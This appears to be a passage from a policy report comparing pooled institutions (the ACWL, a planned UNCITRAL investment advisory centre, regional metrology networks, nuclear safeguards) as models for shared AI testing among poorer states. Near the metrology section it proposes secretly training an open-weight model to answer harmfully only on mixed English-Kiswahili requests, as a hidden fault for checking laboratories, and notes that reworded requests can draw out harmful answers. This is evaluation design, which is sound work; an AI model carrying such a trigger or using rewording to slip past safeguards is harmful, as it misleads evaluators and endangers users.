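The economic argument for pooling applies to AI almost unchanged. A low-resource state needs people who can scrutinise a safety report or design a cyber test, but not often enough to employ them all year. A shared centre would give them steady work and let them build on experience from each job. The saving could be larger than in trade law, because most trade disputes concern one country's exports, while many governments receive the same safety report.

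Graduated fees would suit some of the work, such as testing a chatbot in a ministry's own languages. The centre could cap the bill and base it on the country's income, as the ACWL does. Hourly fees are a poor fit for a common review, because every state benefits whichever one requests it. Reviewing one section of a safety report, estimated earlier at 12 person-weeks, would take 480 hours and cost CHF 19,200 at the ACWL's rate for LDCs. A state has little reason to pay even this if it can wait for another to request the review and then read the result.

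The legal side of the analogy is much weaker. An ACWL lawyer can compare the kava ban with an agreement that both sides have accepted. There is no such agreement on what a frontier AI system must be able to do or refuse, so a reviewer would often have to judge a company against its own promises.

A WTO member must also answer a complaint. An AI developer can ignore a list of questions from Malawi, and Malawi can't take the case to a panel 60 days later. Even the centre for investment disputes that a UN working group is negotiating, modelled on the ACWL, would start in a field that already has treaties and tribunals. For AI, a group of states would itself have to create the duty to answer, through procurement contracts or shared conditions for selling in their markets.

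The ACWL's lawyers can also get evidence more easily than AI testers can. WTO members have to notify each other when they change their trade rules, so the measure in dispute is usually a public document. In AI, the developer holds most of the evidence.

The steady demand for the ACWL's opinions is the most encouraging part of its record for AI, because it suggests that an advisory service can be useful without being tied to a court. Two of the ACWL's three kinds of advice have close equivalents in AI that don't require a developer's cooperation. A centre could tell a government whether a clause in a draft AI standard is testable, or whether a planned rule requires evidence that nobody can produce. The third kind, judging another party's conduct, would be possible for open-weight models and published reports, but would otherwise depend on developers granting access.

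The LDCs' low use of free advice suggests that an AI testing centre may receive few requests if it simply waits for them. Governments depend on exporters to report trade barriers, and they would depend on hospitals, banks, schools and ordinary users to report failing AI systems. Few governments have anyone whose job is to receive such reports. A centre would probably need at least one trained contact in each member government who could recognise a problem and turn it into a question that evaluators can test.

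Secondments are a good way to train those people. An official who had spent nine months running real evaluations would know what to ask for afterwards, and whom to call. The ACWL's four places a year would be too few, because with twenty member states each would get a place only once every five years, while models change every few months. To reduce the risk that trainees leave for industry, the centre might reasonably ask governments to promise them a suitable post before it accepts them. Some work would have to stay closed to trainees, because a developer would be reluctant to let officials from several governments work on an unreleased model and then return to their governments.

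## Copying the trade-law centre for investment disputes

Through UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, governments have negotiated an Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution modelled on the ACWL, with much the same services and budget. The centre does not exist yet, so there are no results to judge, but its planning papers show what happens when governments apply a model from a cheap kind of dispute to an expensive one.

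Many investment treaties let foreign investors who believe a government has harmed their investments take their claims to arbitrators instead of the country's own courts. If the arbitrators find that the government broke the treaty, they can order it to pay compensation.

Poor states often defend these cases badly. EJIL: Talk! recounts that in *De Sutter v. Madagascar*, a single lawyer represented the state against a whole team, and a different lawyer took over midway. Governments also have less control over when they need help than in trade disputes. They can choose not to challenge another country's tariff, but in investment arbitration the investor chooses when to sue and the government has to respond.

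### Nine years to a finished text

UNCITRAL asked a working group to reform investor-state dispute settlement in July 2017, according to its *Issues relating to the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026). The advisory centre was one of several projects, and experts had estimated its costs by 2020. UNCITRAL adopted the centre's statute "in principle" in July 2024. Governments had still not agreed on the budget, each member's share of it, the number of ratifications needed or the location of the headquarters.

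They discussed these gaps at meetings in Bangkok, Yerevan and Paris. The Paris meeting, in December 2025, produced recommendations on most of the financial questions. UNCITRAL's *Summary of the third meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026) sets out these recommendations and a revised draft. UNCITRAL finalised the statute at its session in New York in July 2026.

It did so without choosing a headquarters. Eight governments had offered to host the centre. Most had effectively withdrawn by July, but Thailand and Morocco were still competing. Delegates left the location out of the text to avoid further delay and now hope to recommend one in 2027, according to *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), an account by ICLRC, a Russian legal research centre that sent observers.

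The UN General Assembly still has to adopt the statute. Delegates expected it to do so in December 2026. No vote had been reported by 5 December, but this doesn't suggest a problem, because the Assembly didn't act on UNCITRAL's previous annual report until 15 December 2025.

After adoption, the statute still has to be ratified. Under the draft that went to the July session, it takes effect six months after at least twenty members, including five LDCs, have ratified it and met a financial condition. Delegates have discussed a signing ceremony in mid-to-late 2027, so the centre is unlikely to open before 2028.

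In the meantime, three extra staff at UNCITRAL's secretariat would draft the centre's rules, negotiate with the host country and look for donors. Delegates in Paris heard that the posts would cost about $400,000 a year. By May 2026 the estimate for the whole operation had reached $707,154, according to UNCITRAL's *Issues relating to the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2026), a separate note from the one on the headquarters with the same title. Voluntary contributions must cover all of it, so the work can't begin until somebody donates the money.

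### Ten cases at a time

Delegates settled on a working budget of $4.5 million a year. They had compared three possible sizes for the centre, which UNCITRAL's *Budget samples of the Advisory Centre* describes:

| Staff | Cost per year | Arbitrations at once | Mediations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3.3 million | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| 15 | $4.1 million | 3–4 | 1–2 |
| 21 | $4.9 million | 4–6 | 3–4 |

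EJIL: Talk! reports a later plan for eight legal officers to support up to ten proceedings at once. Those ten may include mediations, since six arbitrations and four mediations also make ten. An arbitration lasts 3.5 years on average, so even if all ten were arbitrations, the centre could accept only about three new ones a year (10 / 3.5 ≈ 2.9). With four to six arbitrations at a time, it could accept one or two a year.

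Investors start 55 to 80 arbitrations a year, and 61% of them involve an LDC or another developing country. LDCs alone faced 43 between 2013 and 2023, or about four a year. If each case lasts 3.5 years, the centre would have to run about fourteen cases at once to defend every LDC (43 / 11 × 3.5 ≈ 13.7), and between 117 and 171 to defend every developing country. Many of these countries would not ask for help, and some, such as Argentina, have their own specialists, but the centre could be full even if most of them stayed away.

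UNCITRAL's own figures on working time suggest that eight lawyers could not fully handle ten arbitrations anyway. Its *Financing of the Advisory Centre and the entry into force* assumes that each staff member can bill 1,128 hours a year and that a case takes 1,850 to 3,700 hours a year. Eight lawyers would have 9,024 hours, enough for two to five cases. Ten cases would take about 16 lawyers at the low estimate and about 33 at the high one. The centre could take on more cases by helping with only some stages of each, but a government without lawyers would then have to find someone else for the rest.

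One arbitration costs about $4 million, at least five times as much as a WTO dispute. EJIL: Talk! asks why governments budgeted about the cost of one arbitration for a centre that is supposed to handle ten at once. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because an arbitration's cost is spread over several years. At that price, ten arbitrations would cost about $11.4 million a year, so the centre would have roughly 40% of what its clients would otherwise spend. Salaried lawyers may be cheaper than private firms, but the budget also has to cover training, translation and administration.

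Delegates treated the figures as illustrative and did not claim that the centre could meet all the demand. They expected the budget to grow as more governments asked for help. Some wanted to start with training and add legal representation later. Others objected that representation mattered most to both beneficiaries and donors and could bring in fees, according to UNCITRAL's *Summary of the second meeting on the operationalization of the Advisory Centre* (2025). The second group probably had the better argument, because other organisations already offer training on investment disputes.

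### Members pay every year

Unlike the ACWL, which relies mostly on rich donors, the new centre would charge every member an annual contribution and let every member ask for help. Delegates made this change because the ACWL's endowment had earned less than its founders expected, so the ACWL had to keep asking for donations. They planned for members' contributions to cover the whole budget at first, and refused to count donations towards the financial condition for opening because donations are too irregular.

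Each member's share depends on its rate in the United Nations' own budget, which reflects its ability to pay. The draft sets a maximum share for each of five groups. Applied to a budget of $4.5 million, the limits are:

| Rate in the UN budget | Example | Maximum share | Maximum per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (LDCs) | Malawi | 1% | $45,000 |
| Up to 0.02% | Fiji | 2.5% | $112,500 |
| Above 0.02%, up to 0.2% | Kenya | 5% | $225,000 |
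| Above 0.2%, up to 1% | Thailand | 7.5% | $337,500 |
| Above 1% | India, Germany | 10% | $450,000 |

The financial condition requires the members' maximum shares to add up to at least 100%, so twenty ratifications may not be enough. Five LDCs and fifteen countries in Kenya's group would reach only 80%. Without any larger economies, the centre would need at least 24 members (five LDCs and nineteen from Kenya's group), and each would have to pay its maximum. Fiji could owe $112,500 every year, whereas the ACWL would charge it CHF 43,000 once.

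Contributions fall as more countries join. UNCITRAL's *Sustainable operations of the Advisory Centre* (2025) gives an example with 32 members, five of them large economies. Those five would each pay $450,000, together covering half the budget, while no LDC would pay more than $7,000. A country in Kenya's group with a UN rate of 0.05% would pay about $35,000 instead of $225,000. The objection that developing countries would carry much of the cost is therefore strongest while the membership is small. But the lower contributions also give governments a reason to wait for others to join first, which could save the country in this example $190,000 a year.

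Some delegates in Paris preferred a fixed contribution for every member of a group, because governments would know the amount before deciding whether to join. Others replied that this would burden poorer members too much. Most delegates favoured contributions based on ability to pay. Delegates also heard the argument that contributions should not count as payment for services, since members ought to join to help build poorer countries' capacity. A finance ministry in a middle-income country may well expect services in return for its contribution.

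Members would also pay for help with disputes. The sample rates are $250 an hour for LDCs, $400 for a middle group and $550 for the richest, plus a $5,000 retainer. The ACWL charges LDCs CHF 40 an hour. UNCITRAL's secretariat based the higher rates on the complexity of the cases and the market price of lawyers, and noted that arbitrators at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, receive $500 an hour.

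At $250 an hour, a case would cost an LDC between $462,500 and $925,000 a year, or $1.6 million to $3.2 million over 3.5 years. Arbitrators, expert witnesses and the arbitration institution would cost extra. UNCITRAL acknowledged that some states might find this too expensive and suggested a yearly or per-case limit. The draft statute sets no such limit. It requires that fees not exceed the centre's costs and that they rise from the poorest group to the richest, and it leaves the rates to the members' governing committee. The committee could adopt a cap, but the centre would then have to replace the lost income.

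### Members who pay but get no help

LDCs would get priority for legal help, and all other members would share a second category. Within each category, the centre would generally help whoever asked first. Delegates considered a middle category for small islands, landlocked countries and other poorer states, but some of the official lists this required are no longer maintained. Kenya and Fiji would therefore have no priority over Germany if it joined. Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal were due to leave the UN's list of LDCs at the end of 2026, which would put them in the second category too.

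Requests from LDCs could take up all of the centre's lawyers' time, so Kenya might pay for years and find no lawyer available when an investor sued it. EJIL: Talk! warns that turning away a large contributor could threaten the centre's finances. This danger is fairly serious under the draft, because a member can leave with thirty days' notice and the others can't always make up the lost income, since every share has a maximum. If the maximum shares add up to exactly 100% and a country in Kenya's group leaves, the centre loses 5% of its income.

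Priority for LDCs is also hard to apply, because the centre commits its lawyers to a case for years. Suppose Kenya takes the last available place in March and Malawi, an LDC, asks for help in April. The centre could make Malawi wait while its arbitration goes ahead, or drop Kenya's case halfway through. It could avoid this choice by keeping a place free for LDCs, but then it would have to turn Kenya away while some of its staff had spare time. The draft leaves such rules to later regulations.

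The working group did not support a proposal to expand capacity with outside lawyers. But the draft lets the centre assess a case before it begins, help a government choose arbitrators and put it in touch with outside lawyers. These services take much less time than running a case, and could greatly help a country that the centre has to turn away.

### Planning an AI centre

The founders of an AI centre could make the same mistake if they copied the ACWL's budget and then divided it among whatever tasks members wanted. They would do better to start with the tasks. Eight specialists have about 350 working weeks a year between them. On the estimates given earlier for work on safety reports, they could review 29 sections of such reports or carry out four company-wide audits, but not both. Because these tasks differ so much in size, a finance ministry could learn almost nothing from a promise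 of "ten evaluations a year".

Shared reviews of safety reports would largely avoid the rationing problem, but the centre would still have to ration tests in a member's own languages and help with incidents. If AI agents broke into systems in three member states in one week, the centre would have to decide whom to help first. Members should agree on how it would choose before they pay. With 350 weeks available, for example, they could keep 100 for emergencies, guarantee each of twenty members five, and use the other 150 for common reviews. An LDC might get extra weeks, but a middle-income member would at least know what its contribution had bought.

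Nine years is also a long time in AI. If governments had begun such a process when the first AI institutes appeared in November 2023, they would finish the text in late 2032. An AI treaty might take less time, since UNCITRAL's working group was reforming a whole system of dispute settlement and sought every state's agreement. The ACWL opened within two years of its treaty's signing. Still, a few governments that wanted an AI centre soon would probably have to start it under an ordinary contract, perhaps inside an existing institution, and negotiate a treaty while it operated.

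The founding states could put the rules members need to rely on, such as guaranteed help, in the founding agreement and leave test methods and fees to regulations that are easier to change. They would also need to choose a location early. Bangkok and Rabat are competing to host the investment-dispute centre, a small office of lawyers. If the AI centre were meant to test unreleased models, the choice would also depend on whether developers and their governments trusted the host country to keep those models secure.

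## Regional metrology and the mutual recognition of measurements

States can share expertise without building a common headquarters. For measurements of mass, temperature, time and many other quantities, national laboratories divide the work and accept each other's certificates. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures reported to a WTO committee in June that institutes from more than 100 countries take part (BIPM, 2026). A small state can therefore get accurate measurements that it couldn't make itself.

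### Why a small state need not own every standard

Metrology is the science of measurement. Much of it is calibration, which means comparing an instrument with a more accurate one to find out how far off it is. An inspector checks a shop's scale with a set of weights. A national laboratory calibrates the inspector's weights against better ones, and sends its own best weights to a still more accurate laboratory, often abroad. The scale is traceable if an unbroken chain of these comparisons, each with a known uncertainty, connects it to the international definition of the kilogram.

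Exporters need such chains because foreign buyers and regulators often reject results from laboratories that can't prove their competence. But a country does not need to provide every link itself. The Caribbean Development Bank's *Draft Terms of Reference* for a measurement expert states that no country in the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) could sustain a full range of measurement services, since the equipment is costly and only specialised technicians can use it.

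Saint Lucia had 167,000 people in 2010, and Regis (2015), in *SIM Time and Frequency Workshop*, counted five staff in the metrology department of its standards bureau. The bureau received a donated time standard in 2010 and, in 2013, a donated server to distribute the time, but the two were incompatible. A card that might have connected them was expensive, and the staff weren't sure it would work. A donor that gave a ministry GPUs but no engineers could cause a similar problem.

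### How a laboratory gets its results accepted

A national metrology institute usually keeps its country's most accurate measurement standards, and it can designate other laboratories for particular quantities, such as radiation. The institutes work through six regional organisations, which arrange comparisons, training and reviews. SIM, the Inter-American Metrology System, covers the Americas, and AFRIMETS covers Africa. The main members of AFRIMETS are five sub-regional groups, a structure its founders chose to encourage neighbours to cooperate. Germany's and South Africa's institutes helped create AFRIMETS, and it became Africa's official regional organisation in October 2008, according to e-medida, a Spanish metrology journal.

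The rules for accepting results date from 1999, when institutes from 38 countries and two international organisations signed the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), BIPM's executive body. Each signatory recognises the others' calibration certificates, but only for the quantities and ranges listed in a public database. Metrologists call each entry a calibration and measurement capability. A signatory with no entries can join comparisons and training, but other institutes have no duty to accept its certificates.

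Jamaica was the first Caribbean country to get its capabilities into the database. Sanz and Becerra (2007), in *Metrology in Developing Economies*, describe how its mass laboratory did this (Sanz had worked at the Jamaican bureau):

1. The laboratory took part in a comparison, in which several laboratories measured the same object. SIM organised one for mass in 2005 at Jamaica's suggestion, and Mexico's institute ran it.
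2. It showed that it had a quality system, with written procedures, an analysis of uncertainty, competent staff, internal audits and a way to deal with results that don't match. German accreditors had already required Jamaica to follow ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. A laboratory without accreditation can instead ask experts from other institutes to visit and vouch for it.
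3. It stated exactly what it could measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. SIM's specialists in mass checked this claim against the evidence.
4. A joint committee sent the claim to the other regional organisations, and Jamaica had to resolve any objections.
5. Once every region had approved the claim, the capability went into the database.

Jamaica's laboratory was less accurate than some of its peers and had no national prototype of the kilogram. These limits didn't disqualify it, because the reviewers were judging whether the evidence supported the accuracy it claimed. The same principle could help a poor country's AI laboratory, which might never be able to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks but could still prove that it scores answers in Hausa reliably.

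### The agreement score

In a comparison, a weight or an instrument travels from one laboratory to the next. Each laboratory normally reports its result before seeing the others'. The organisers can then compare any two results, *a* and *b*, with a simple score:

*E* = |*a* − *b*| / √(*U*ₐ² + *U*ᵦ²)

*U* is the expanded uncertainty, usually twice the standard uncertainty, so the range from *a* − *U*ₐ to *a* + *U*ₐ should contain the true value about 95% of the time. A score above 1 means the results disagree, because the gap between them is larger than the two stated uncertainties can readily account for.

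Suppose one laboratory finds that a 2-kilogram weight is 4 milligrams too heavy, with an uncertainty of 3 milligrams, and another finds that it is 1 milligram too heavy, with an uncertainty of 4 milligrams. The score is 3 / √(9 + 16) = 0.6, so the results agree. If both had claimed an uncertainty of 1 milligram, the score would be about 2.1, and at least one of them would have to find its mistake or report a larger uncertainty.

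A laboratory could pass every comparison by claiming an enormous uncertainty, but customers would see that uncertainty in the database, and anyone who needed precise measurements would go elsewhere.

### Saint Lucia and its neighbour's laboratory

Caribbean institutes used to seek calibration services separately, from other institutes or private firms. In 2010 CROSQ, CARICOM's standards organisation, devised Caribbean Reference Laboratories, which would each serve the whole region for one quantity. *Strategies for Developing Metrology in SIDS*, by Tomlinson, who was CROSQ's metrology officer, explains how the region chooses them. CROSQ considers staff skill, how developed the service already is, and whether domestic demand can sustain it. Regional money then helps the chosen laboratory improve, but the laboratory gets the title only after it has accreditation or an entry in the international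 database.

The mass laboratory at the Bureau of Standards Jamaica became the first of these in February 2013. The Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)* requires a specified laboratory to verify the country's primary standards before anyone uses them. Under the regional scheme, Saint Lucia can send its reference weights to Jamaica, which returns them with a certificate stating their errors and uncertainties. Saint Lucia's five metrologists can then use those weights to calibrate other weights at home, including the ones inspectors take to shops.

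Saint Lucia also had to show that its own staff could do this reliably. BSI, the British standards body, reports that a three-year project trained 155 people there. Jamaica's accreditation agency, which is separate from the bureau that calibrates weights, then accredited the calibration laboratory. It was the first accredited calibration laboratory in the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States.

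Relying on a neighbour's laboratory has risks. After the Jamaican laboratory was recognised, it had trouble controlling its indoor climate and had to reduce its scope from class E2 weights to the less accurate class F1. For a 1-kilogram weight, the permitted error is 1.6 milligrams in class E2 and 5 milligrams in F1. Anyone in the region who needed E2 had to find another laboratory until a project with World Bank funding restored Jamaica's capability. An AI testing network with only one laboratory for each language could similarly lose its ability to test in a language if two engineers resigned.

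The cost of transport is another difficulty. A German-funded project delivered 500 kilograms of heavy weights to the region's institutes in 2012, but many such weights go uncalibrated because shipping them abroad is so expensive. Tomlinson describes a plan for two metrologists from Saint Lucia to travel around the region and calibrate them on site. Saint Lucia would then sell this service to its neighbours while relying on Jamaica for its own most accurate measurements.

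### Which countries have accepted capabilities

The countries in the arrangement produce about 98% of the world's GDP and have 85% of its people, but most accepted capabilities belong to a minority of them. Mesopartner, a consultancy, took these figures from the database in June 2020:

| Region | Accepted capabilities | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 11,363 | 44% |
| Asia-Pacific | 6,453 | 25% |
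| Americas | 4,685 | 18.1% |
| Eurasia (mostly former Soviet states) | 2,650 | 10.3% |
| Africa | 641 | 2.5% |
| Gulf states | 0 | 0% |

The total has barely changed since and was 26,165 in June 2025. South Africa had 533 of Africa's 634 capabilities in 2018, or 84%, while Egypt had 39 and Kenya 17, according to a presentation that BIPM hosts. Only four African countries had any in 2017, but the number has since grown. New Era's *NSI’s calibration certificates now internationally recognised* reported Namibia's first entries, and by 2025 Ethiopia had one in mass or fluid flow, while Tanzania and Botswana had capabilities under regional review.

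In *How the Caribbean Fits Into the International Metrology System*, Gittens and Tomlinson (2021) counted 22 accepted capabilities in Jamaica, all in mass measurement. They counted none in the eleven CARICOM states that had joined the arrangement together in 2005, more than fifteen years earlier.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disadvantage. A country doesn't need its own entry for every quantity if a neighbour's laboratory can do the work, and one very precise capability may be worth more than ten basic ones. But a state with no entries depends on others for every measurement that needs international recognition, and it has little to offer them in return.

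### Fees and donors

A state that doesn't want full membership of BIPM can become an associate fairly cheaply. Its institute can then publish capabilities and, under some conditions, take part in training. The minimum fee is 0.1% of what full members pay in total, according to BIPM's *Calculation of the individual subscriptions for Associates* (2025). Members owe €13,559,016 for 2026, so the minimum is €13,559.

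The eleven CARICOM states share one associate membership, and BIPM calculates their fee as if they were a single country. If their combined share is at the minimum, they pay an average of about €1,233 each. Gittens and Tomlinson expect CARICOM to be the only group ever allowed to join this way. For small states to join an AI network together, its rules would probably have to include that option from the start.

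In 2011 BIPM's members decided that associates with sufficiently developed laboratories should become full members. An associate that qualified but declined would see its fee rise over five years to 90% of a full member's. Having an accepted capability was one of the criteria, so gaining one could lead to a higher fee. At 2026 rates, the smallest states' annual fees would have risen from €13,559 to about €61,000. Some small states fell into arrears and risked exclusion, so in 2017 the committee exempted any country whose share of the UN budget is 0.02% or less. In October 2026 the members adopted a resolution on universal membership, the draft of which included a new observer status for states that have not yet joined.

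Equipment, buildings and staff cost far more than membership, and in the Caribbean donors provide much of the money for them. According to PTB, Germany's metrology institute, the EU gave €4.5 million to a regional project that ran from September 2019 to February 2024. The EU is now giving another €3 million until November 2027 (CROSQ, 2025). The EU money also pays for work on standards, accreditation and training. Germany, the World Bank and the regional development banks have also helped.

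Such support can be fragile. The Organization of American States used to pay for Caribbean metrologists to attend SIM's activities, and when its funding fell, their attendance dropped. AFRIMETS has to pay for objects to measure, their transport and the travel of expert reviewers. In a 2025 presentation, it proposed a membership fee to help pay for its technical work.

### Two laboratories test the same chatbot

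The agreement score works for AI tests as well. Suppose two laboratories each put 500 prompts to the same chatbot. One finds 30 harmful answers, a failure rate of 6%, and the other finds 50, or 10%. If the prompts are independent, the standard uncertainty of a failure rate *p* from *n* prompts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Doubling it gives the expanded uncertainty:

*U*ₐ = 2 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500) ≈ 0.0212

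*U*ᵦ = 2 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) ≈ 0.0268

*E* = 0.04 / √(0.0212² + 0.0268²) ≈ 1.17

If both laboratories were measuring the same rate, sampling error would produce a gap at least this large only about once in fifty tries, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The laboratories may have used prompts of different difficulty, different model settings, or readers with different ideas about what counts as harmful.

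The score depends heavily on the number of prompts. If each laboratory had used only 300 prompts and found the same failure rate as before, *E* would be about 0.91, and the laboratories would appear to agree. A good score on a small test is weak evidence of agreement, so organisers should decide beforehand how big a difference they want to detect.

If both laboratories use the same 500 prompts, they can learn much more. Suppose 28 prompts produced a failure at both. Then 2 did so only at the first laboratory and 22 only at the second. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split. The evidence of a real difference is therefore stronger than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes independent results, and results from shared prompts are not independent. The laboratories can also read the 24 pairs of answers where their results differ to find out why.

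When many laboratories are compared in pairs, a few high scores are normal. Ten laboratories make 45 pairs, and about two of them would score above 1 by chance even if every laboratory had done the test perfectly. Comparing each laboratory with one reference value is usually better.

### How an AI network could use this

Metrology institutes already take part in AI testing. NIST is America's national metrology institute and houses the American AI institute, and France's metrology institute, LNE, is one of the bodies that make up the French AI institute. The network of AI institutes based its first best-practice document partly on a NIST guide. UK AISI says that evaluators who want comparable results should pay attention to how they generate a model's answers, including the settings they run it with, and how they analyse those answers, including the scoring criteria.

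Two laboratories can follow the same guidance and still get different results. An AI network could check for this by comparing laboratories in three stages. First, every laboratory would independently score the same few hundred answers. This needs no GPUs or access to a model, so a low-resource state could take part immediately. Next, the laboratories would run the same prompts on the same open-weight model. Finally, each would write its own prompts for an agreed risk. If their results matched in the first two stages but not in the third, the difference would probably come from how well their prompts drew out the model's behaviour.

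The organisers could also use a model with known faults. For example, they might train an open-weight model to give harmful answers only when a request mixes English and Kiswahili, without telling the laboratories. A laboratory that reported no problems would learn that its method misses such cases. The model would serve roughly the same purpose as the certified reference materials that chemists use to check their instruments.

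Laboratories that did well could then specialise. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggested that countries might divide evaluation work by geography or theme. Kenya could test in Kiswahili for its neighbours, and a richer member could test whether models help with cyberattacks. The Caribbean's criteria would be a sensible way to choose among candidates, especially whether a laboratory has enough demand at home to keep going when a project ends.

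Accepting one another's test reports could save governments a lot of time. In the earlier example, testing one chatbot in ten languages took about 149 hours of reading. If ten governments each did this, they would spend about 1,490 hours in total. If each tested one language and accepted the other nine reports, they would spend about 149 hours in total, or 298 if a second laboratory repeated every test.

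That second laboratory would often be worth paying for. If only one institute can test in Telugu, nobody can tell whether its Telugu results are right. The institute could still take part in a comparison in English, but accurate scoring in English doesn't establish that its Telugu scoring is accurate. An AI testing network would therefore need some overlap between specialists, even though overlap reduces the savings.

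A government would also need to know which reports to accept. A database for AI could describe each laboratory's capability in the same form as the one for measurements:

| | Mass laboratory | Hypothetical AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Mass of a weight | Share of requests from an agreed set on fraud that get a harmful answer |
| Range | 1 milligram to 20 kilograms | Single questions in Kiswahili, failure rates of 1% to 50% |
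| Uncertainty | Low enough for class E2 weights | About 3 percentage points at a failure rate of 10% |
| Evidence | Comparisons, reviewed quality system | Blind comparisons, reviewed scoring guide |

Under such an entry, Tanzania could accept a Kenyan report on how a chatbot answers questions about fraud, but would have no reason to accept one on AI agents or biological weapons until Kenya had shown that it was competent in those areas too.

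### Problems that mass laboratories don't have

Laboratories can compare their results only if they measure the same thing. In one Caribbean comparison, Grenada's laboratory took its measurements in February 2015 and Mexico's took the reference measurements in March 2018. An AI model could be obsolete long before a comparison that slow ended, and a developer can change a model behind its public interface at any time. An open-weight model is much more stable, because laboratories can check that they have exactly the same file. With a closed model, laboratories could all test at the same time and repeat some of the prompts at the end to detect changes. An accepted report would have to name the version of the model tested and expire when the developer replaced that version.

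Even the same version of a model can behave differently inside different products. A bank's chatbot, for example, may have filters, instructions and tools that the underlying model lacks. Two laboratories that test the same model inside different products could report different failure rates and both be correct. Singapore's AI institute, in guidance that UK AISI summarises, recommends testing whole systems in realistic conditions.

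AI testing also has no equivalent of the kilogram, because evaluators don't yet agree on what makes an answer harmful, and the right judgment may depend on local law. Physical metrology has a similar problem, since some quantities depend on an agreed procedure. The Rockwell hardness of steel, for instance, depends on how far a tool of a specified shape sinks into the metal under a specified force. AI institutes could similarly define a failure rate by fixing the prompts, settings and scoring rules. But a different set of prompts would define a different quantity, and converting between the two would be harder than converting pounds to kilograms.

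Published test questions can end up in a model's training data and make its score meaningless. Metrology doesn't have this problem, because publishing the procedure for weighing a kilogram doesn't change the kilogram. Some questions would also be dangerous to publish, but keeping them secret makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a test. A network could let visiting reviewers from other institutes inspect the secret questions, just as metrologists visit each other's laboratories. The network would also have to replace the questions regularly and check that the new set was about as hard as the old one.

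### When laboratories agree on the wrong number

The most serious difficulty is validity, or whether a test measures what its users care about. Suppose two laboratories find failure rates of 4% and 5% on 500 plainly worded requests each. *E* is about 0.38, so their results agree well. If people who reword their requests get harmful answers 30% of the time, both laboratories greatly underestimate the danger. More comparisons wouldn't reveal this, because every laboratory would use the same kind of request.

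The agreement score was not designed to solve that problem. A pharmacist who knows the mass of a tablet's active ingredient can rely on separate medical research to know what dose is safe. Research on AI doesn't yet link a score on a set of fraud prompts to the amount of fraud that would follow in a similar way. Testing laboratories also couldn't check most claims about a developer's conduct, however closely their results agreed.

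A network could at least check whether its scores predict actual harm. If the laboratories ranked five chatbots by how often they helped with fraud, and the order in later police reports and complaints was completely different, the test would probably need replacing. Most governments don't collect the incident records this check requires, including which chatbot was involved and how many people used it. Without user numbers, a chatbot with strong safeguards might look worse than others simply because more people use it.

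## Nuclear safeguards: mutual inspection and shared laboratories

Metrologists can usually assume that everyone in a comparison wants the right answer, but nuclear inspectors can't, because a state that owns nuclear material may have a reason to hide some of it. Safeguards are the inspections, records and measurements used to check that nobody is diverting the material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other through a joint inspectorate.

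### Checking a declaration

A state begins by declaring what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it, and what has moved in or out. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the operator's records, measure some of the material and take samples. Cameras and seals help them check that nobody has moved anything between visits. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes the last stage of the Brazilian-Argentine system as judging whether the state's information is complete, correct and valid.

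Much of this work is bookkeeping. For a plant that handles uranium as powder or gas, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left, but the inspectors measure 519. The missing kilogram could easily be measurement error if the uncertainty of the whole calculation is 2 kilograms, but the operator would need to explain it if the uncertainty is only 0.3 kilograms.

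Inspectors can measure a random sample instead of every item. Suppose a store holds 200 fuel assemblies and the operator has replaced ten with dummies. If the inspectors pick 50 at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one dummy. The operator can't prepare, because it doesn't know which 50 they will choose.

### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In the 1970s and early 1980s, military governments in Argentina and Brazil sped up their nuclear programmes, and many people abroad feared that one or both would build a bomb. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes how engineers from the two countries began cooperating before their political leaders were ready to renounce nuclear weapons. From the mid-1980s, a joint technical group met every month to work out a common system of accounting for nuclear materials. In July 1991, the two governments signed a treaty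 creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system.

ABACC is small, with twelve officials, six from each country, and eleven support staff, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The two top officials swap posts every year, and a commission with two members from each government supervises them. The hundred inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and ABACC calls them up for particular missions. Argentine inspectors inspect only Brazilian facilities, and vice versa.

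| ABACC's work in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality of the inspectors | Brazilian | Argentine |
| Facilities under safeguards | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections to verify the full stock | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a facility's design | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil had half as many facilities but took up more than twice as many inspector-days. One reason was the Angra 2 power station, where inspectors had to be present almost continuously from April to September while the operator moved used fuel into dry storage. ABACC called on 55 of its inspectors that year, who spent an average of about ten days each in the field. The work continues at about the same pace, with ABACC listing 119 inspections and 98 inspectors for 2025.

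Dunlap put ABACC's budget at about $5 million a year in 2022, roughly the same as the ACWL's. Argentina and Brazil each pay half. ABACC can't afford its own laboratories, so it uses existing ones in both countries, and an Argentine laboratory may analyse a Brazilian sample.

ABACC can send inspectors from the industry who work with the same technology at home, whereas IAEA inspectors may visit plants whose technology they don't know in detail. Using people from the industry also creates a conflict of interest, but sending them across the border reduces it, since an Argentine engineer has no Brazilian employer to please. Tropepi and Danese (2025), in *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials*, a letter from the two countries' UN ambassadors, say this arrangement helps keep the results impartial. However, both governments also want the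 rest of the world to believe that they have no weapons programme, and two friendly neighbours might go easy on each other.

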